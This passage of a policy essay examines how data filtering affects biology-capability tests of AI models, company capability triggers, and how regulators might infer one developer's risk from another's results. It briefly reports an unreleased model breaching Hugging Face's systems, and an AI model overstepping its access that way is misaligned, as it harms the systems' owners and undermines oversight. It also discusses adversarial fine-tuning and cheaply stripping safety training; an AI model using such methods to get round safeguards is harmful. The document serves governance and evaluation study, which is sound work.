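O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed, filtered model could also use this control over documents to open a library of dual-use papers to trusted users and withhold it from everyone else. Virologists could then work with the sensitive literature without the developer having to train a second model for them. If the model also used circuit breaking, the developer would have to switch it off for those users, because it would prevent the model from using the library. The library would also give virologists only what the papers contain, which may not include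 the practical knowledge that an unfiltered model had absorbed.

### Testing a filtered model with documents

A closed-book score understates what a filtered model can do for someone who has documents. An evaluator who wants to know how much protection remains needs four scores, for the filtered and unfiltered versions of a model with and without documents. The share of the gap that the documents close is

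share closed = 1 − (unfiltered open-book − filtered open-book) ÷ (unfiltered closed-book − filtered closed-book)

A result of 0 means that the documents left the gap as it was, and 1 means that they removed it.

Questions that are trivial with the document, as O'Brien and colleagues intended theirs to be, are unsuitable for this purpose because the share will be close to 1 for almost any filter. Questions that most models can answer from memory are also unsuitable. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own search product, notes that GPT-4 scored 95.1% on MMLU's college biology questions without retrieval in 2023. Retrieval could add only a few points to that, about as much as scores vary between runs.

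*BioStudyBench* (2026) has a more suitable design. It uses biomedical studies first made public between July and September 2026 and excludes findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question alone. Each model attempts each of 25 tasks three times from prior knowledge and three times with data and tools, with up to 300 turns and 90 minutes per attempt. Because the findings are so new, every model is roughly like a filtered one, with a general background in biology but without the specific facts. However, the tasks involve analysing data and cover ordinary biomedicine.

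A test of filtering would instead need questions about facts old enough for the unfiltered model to have learned. Otherwise neither version would have learned them, and the comparison wouldn't measure the filter's effect. The test should also have the model search for papers itself in some runs and give it the right ones in others, to separate failures to find the papers from failures to understand them.

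Reflection's knowledge tests of 13 open-weight models were all closed-book, so gpt-oss-120b's scores on them are best read as a lower limit on what it could do with a browser or a folder of papers.

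## What does one developer's test result say about another developer's model?

A regulator seldom has equally good evidence about every developer's models. It might have a thorough biology report on one company's model but only general benchmark scores for a rival's, and have to decide whether the report is also evidence about the rival's model. If the two companies treated hazardous biology differently in training, relying on the report can lead the regulator to overestimate or underestimate the rival model's risk. This mistake does the most harm when a rule requires someone to act on the result.

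### Capability triggers

Such a rule contains a capability trigger, a measured level of dangerous capability at which a rule or agreement requires action, such as a halt in training. Most existing triggers are in safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold in biology, the company takes a step it named in advance, such as restricting the model to verified users or, at a higher threshold, not releasing it publicly.

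METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

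Most of these thresholds are described in words, though METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two companies could therefore mean quite different things when they both report that a model is below the threshold.

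OpenAI acted on a trigger with GPT-6 Astra, though for cyberattacks, not biology. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter safeguards to Astra's results and to a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company.

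OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in its *Path to Astra*, about three weeks after it had first acted. In June 2025 it had also acted early, strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. All these measures applied to OpenAI's own models.

### Proposals to halt together

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade nine developers, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

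Anthropic and OpenAI have instead endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, these pauses would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

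A company's policy only has to cover what happens when one of its own models crosses a threshold. Companies that agree to halt together also have to decide whether the others must halt when one company's model crosses the threshold, and whether the others may continue when one company's model passes its test.

### Two inferences that filtering weakens

Suppose two developers have models of equal general ability. For either model, the score on a biology test is roughly

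score = U − f − r

Here U is the score the model would have reached if its developer had removed no knowledge and the test had elicited the model's full ability. The model loses f points to filtering or unlearning and r points to refusals or weak testing. Both losses are normally zero or positive, so a model's score is a lower limit on U.

If both models have the same U, a high score for one shows that the other would also score high if its developer had removed nothing. A low score shows very little about the other model until the regulator knows f and r for the model it tested. The table applies this to four cases, assuming equal U and thorough testing of both models.

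| Who filtered | Tested model crossed the trigger | Tested model stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | The other model probably crossed | The other model probably stayed below |
| Only the other model's developer | The other model may be below, so a halt could be a false alarm | The other model probably stayed below |
| Only the tested model's developer | The other model probably crossed | The other model may have crossed unnoticed |
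| Both developers | Depends on which filter removed more | Depends on which filter removed more |

If one model crosses a biothreat capability threshold, we can't infer that its peers have too if their developers filtered out biothreat knowledge. If only the tested model's developer filtered, a result below the threshold doesn't show that its peers are also below it.

Models of equal general ability don't always have the same U, even without filters. The gap between a model's scores on two of SecureBio's biology tests varied by almost 12 points among three open-weight models with no documented biology filter. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its cyber ability was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A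 regulator who judged the model's cyber ability from its general ability would have slightly underestimated it.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in 2024 that the capabilities and limitations of closed models were good indicators of what open-weight models might later be able and unable to do. This is reasonable for capabilities, because a closed model that crosses a trigger shows that the level is attainable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly treats the lag between closed and open models as time for cyber defenders to prepare. Limitations are a much weaker indicator. If a closed model does badly on pathogens because its developer filtered the training data, an unfiltered open model could do much better.

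### Why missing a dangerous model is worse

A false alarm is easier to discover and correct than a false assurance of safety. A developer whose filtered model faces an unnecessary halt has a strong reason to ask for a test that could prove the regulator wrong. Few people have a similar incentive to test a model that the regulator already presumes safe, and its developer may prefer not to know. If the weights are open, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded when someone finds the mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

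A test result that places a model below a danger threshold is also weaker evidence than one that places it above. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. If a developer struggles to rule out a threshold for its own model, it can hardly do so for a competitor's.

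False alarms still delay useful biology research. They also give a developer that paid for filtering less reason to filter its next model, because it faces the same restrictions as everyone else. A regulator that always assumed the worst would avoid some dangerous mistakes now, but might see more unfiltered models later.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a rule is triggered when a model scores 50% on a biology test (all numbers here are invented). Developer A's model, trained on unfiltered data, scores 55%. Developer B's model has the same general ability, but B filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. B's model scores 35% as released, 42% after adversarial fine-tuning, and 51% when given relevant documents. Neither model refuses any questions.

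| Condition the rule names | Model A | Model B | Does B cross 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, from memory | 55% | 35% | No |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | At least 55% | 42% | No |
| With documents | At least 55% | 51% | Yes |
| Highest score under any condition above | At least 55% | 51% | Yes |

The table assumes that fine-tuning and documents don't make A's model worse.

If a regulator tests only A's model and assumes that B's has also crossed the trigger, the assumption is wrong for B's model as released and after fine-tuning, but right when that model is given documents. B's model as released scores 15 points below the trigger, but a regulator who tests only that version and concludes that A's model is also safe would be wrong under every condition.

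The right test condition depends partly on how B offers the model. The as-released score measures what the model can do for a user who supplies no documents, but almost any user can paste in a paper. The fine-tuned score matters if B publishes the weights, sells fine-tuning as a service or has the weights stolen. Someone with the weights could also both fine-tune the model and give it documents. The example has no score for that combination, which could be higher than 51%.

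B's result with documents is so close to the trigger that chance could change the verdict. A test of 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so a model whose true score is 51% would score below 50% about four times in ten.

The rule also has to set the burden of proof. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, before it had shown that the model had reached it. A rule of that kind might require the whole 95% margin of error to lie below the trigger. The upper limit for B's fine-tuned model is

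42 + 1.96 × 4.9 ≈ 51.6

so it would fail, even though its score is eight points below the trigger. As released, its upper limit is

35 + 1.96 × 4.8 ≈ 44.4

and it would still pass.

### Does filtering count as lower capability or as a safeguard?

Whether B benefits from filtering depends on how the rule treats filtering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe biological triggers in their policies. The table shortens the wording that METR compiled in December 2025, some of which has since changed. Anthropic has moved to version 3.0 of its policy, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

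| Company and level | What the model would have to do | Where safeguards come in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with tools available in 2021 | After OpenAI has rated the capability |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | After the rating, which determines the safeguards required |
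| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | After the rating, which assumes no mitigation |
| Meta, critical | Uniquely enable a threat scenario that could be catastrophic | Meta halts development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply their thresholds before counting safeguards, so a classifier on the company's servers should not lower a model's rating. Meta decides whether to halt based on both the rating and whether it can reduce the risk. Microsoft's policy shows the danger of rating a model with its safeguards in place. As METR quotes it, a model can qualify as Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it does not respond to questions about such attacks. Taken literally, this means refusal training alone could qualify a model as Low even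 if the knowledge remained in its weights.

None of the four definitions settles how to treat pretraining data filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic rate what a model can do, which filtering may reduce, so they would probably treat the effect as lower capability. Google DeepMind defines its levels "absent mitigation measures", so if filtering is a mitigation, the company would have to estimate what an unfiltered version could do, even if it never trained one. Researchers tend to classify filtering as a safeguard. Casper and colleagues list training data curation as a technical safeguard, and Zhang reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report counts interventions in training as one layer of risk mitigation.

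If filtering counts as lower capability, B's model passes as released, and B might not have to add classifiers or protect the weights more strictly, even though a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. If filtering counts as a safeguard, B has to treat its model as though it scored about 55%, and can count the filter in its favor only later, when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

A sensible compromise is to count filtering as a reduction in capability, but to rate the model after it has been fine-tuned and given access to documents. B would then get credit only for the part of the reduction that lasts. OpenAI came close to this when it applied its High threshold to the version of gpt-oss-120b that Wallace and colleagues had fine-tuned and given a web browser. Because they did not retrain the model on the filtered documents, OpenAI may still have given filtering too much credit.

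The policies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Once another company has published an equally capable model, Meta's may no longer meet that description, so a competitor's decision not to filter could help Meta's model stay below the threshold.

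### What developers of open-weight models test

Few developers of open-weight models fine-tune a model and then rate it. In a review by Paskov and colleagues, which RAND published in May 2026, only one of 37 model families met all four "proportional evaluation" criteria (PE1 to PE4). These criteria call for evaluations in proportion to the distinct risks of open weights, which practices designed for closed models do not account for.

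*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that evaluations under malicious fine-tuning are uncommon, citing the review among other work. It adds that researchers still lack a rigorous way to estimate a model's worst-case behavior after tampering.

For many open-weight models, a regulator will therefore have only a score for the model as released, if it has one. In the example, that score is the 35% that makes A's model look safest. The regulator also cannot apply the results from the one well-evaluated family to the other 36, because their developers may have removed less of the hazardous material, or none of it.

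### Halting one model line or all comparable ones

If A's model crosses the trigger, the regulator could halt only A's model line or every model of comparable ability.

Only A's model has direct evidence against it, which is a good reason to halt it alone. EU law also requires regulators to act in proportion to their aims, and a halt on B's model would be harder to justify based on A's result. Letting B continue because it removed the hazardous material gives developers a reason to filter. A narrow halt can also start quickly, as when OpenAI paused its Astra work without waiting for an international agreement.

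However, if only A had to halt, all of its competitors could go on training. If a third developer, C, neither filtered nor tested its model, that model could be as dangerous as A's and face no restriction. If A expects to stop while C continues, it also has a reason to test less thoroughly or keep the result to itself.

Halting all comparable models would stop C and spare A the competitive loss, but the regulator would have to define "comparable". If it means similar general ability or similar training compute, the halt also stops B and removes one of the benefits of filtering. If it means similar biology scores, the regulator has to test every model first and no longer needs to infer anything from A's result.

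A better rule would require testing the other models when one crosses the trigger. A would halt, and every developer of a comparable model would have to submit results by a deadline. The halt would then extend to any model that crossed the trigger or whose developer submitted no results. B could show that its filter holds up, and C would gain nothing by avoiding tests. Developers would have to wait for the results before releasing open-weight models.

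Under this arrangement, C could still train until the deadline, and the arrangement would work only where governments could enforce it. Voluntary policies would not cover every developer either. The Future of Life Institute recommends that four of the nine developers it grades (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) publish a full safety framework.

Results for one model may not apply to the same company's other models either. OpenAI documented a filter for gpt-oss but has not confirmed using one for GPT-6 Astra. If a developer had changed or dropped its filter between models, a low score for the earlier model would be weak evidence about the later one.

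### What a regulator would need

A regulator comparing A's model with B's has to know how much of each score is due to removed knowledge and how much to refusals or weak testing. Details of each developer's filter would help the regulator judge the effect of removal. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computation it used to do so, which makes precise comparisons difficult. A developer reluctant to publish these details could give them to the regulator in confidence. The regulator would still need a test, because two filters that remove the same share of text can remove very different amounts of knowledge.

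The regulator would also need the same tests to be run in the same way on every model. Government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI already test models from several developers. They can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, but for a closed model they depend on the access its developer grants. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, says that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access.

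Tests of fine-tuned and search-enabled versions need a standard attacker. One developer might report a "fine-tuned" score after spending $200, and another after assuming, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that the attacker has millions of dollars' worth of computing. Those scores are not comparable. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing:

- technical sophistication
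- prior knowledge of the subject
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

A regulator could specify these in the rule, so that A and B face the same attack. For a model with web search, the rule would also have to specify which documents or search tools the attacker can use.

Finally, the regulator needs versions of the models with refusals switched off. For a closed model, usually only the developer can supply one, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. For an open-weight model, an evaluator can remove the refusals cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs.

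### What the law requires

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, each company defines its own risk tiers, so a model that crosses one company's tier may fall below another's. The Code is a voluntary guide that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to help them evaluate systemic risks, as they have had to do since August 2025. In Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, companies that sign the Code agree to define measurable tiers based on what their models can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They may also consider other factors, including a model's tendencies and estimates of risk.

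The Code also applies to open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the Code acknowledges that these models are hard to monitor after release and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Describing a biology filter is optional in the EU's separate template for summarising training data.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. As in the EU, the developer chooses the thresholds. Zhang concludes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks and have not prescribed specific technical measures. A developer can therefore publish a clear threshold but apply it only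 to the model as released, which leaves a regulator little basis for comparing that developer with a competitor that tests after fine-tuning.

The US federal government also has a voluntary safety review for AI models but has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including those from Meta and Reflection. If so, it leaves out the models that anyone can fine-tune. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company could, with minimal evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.
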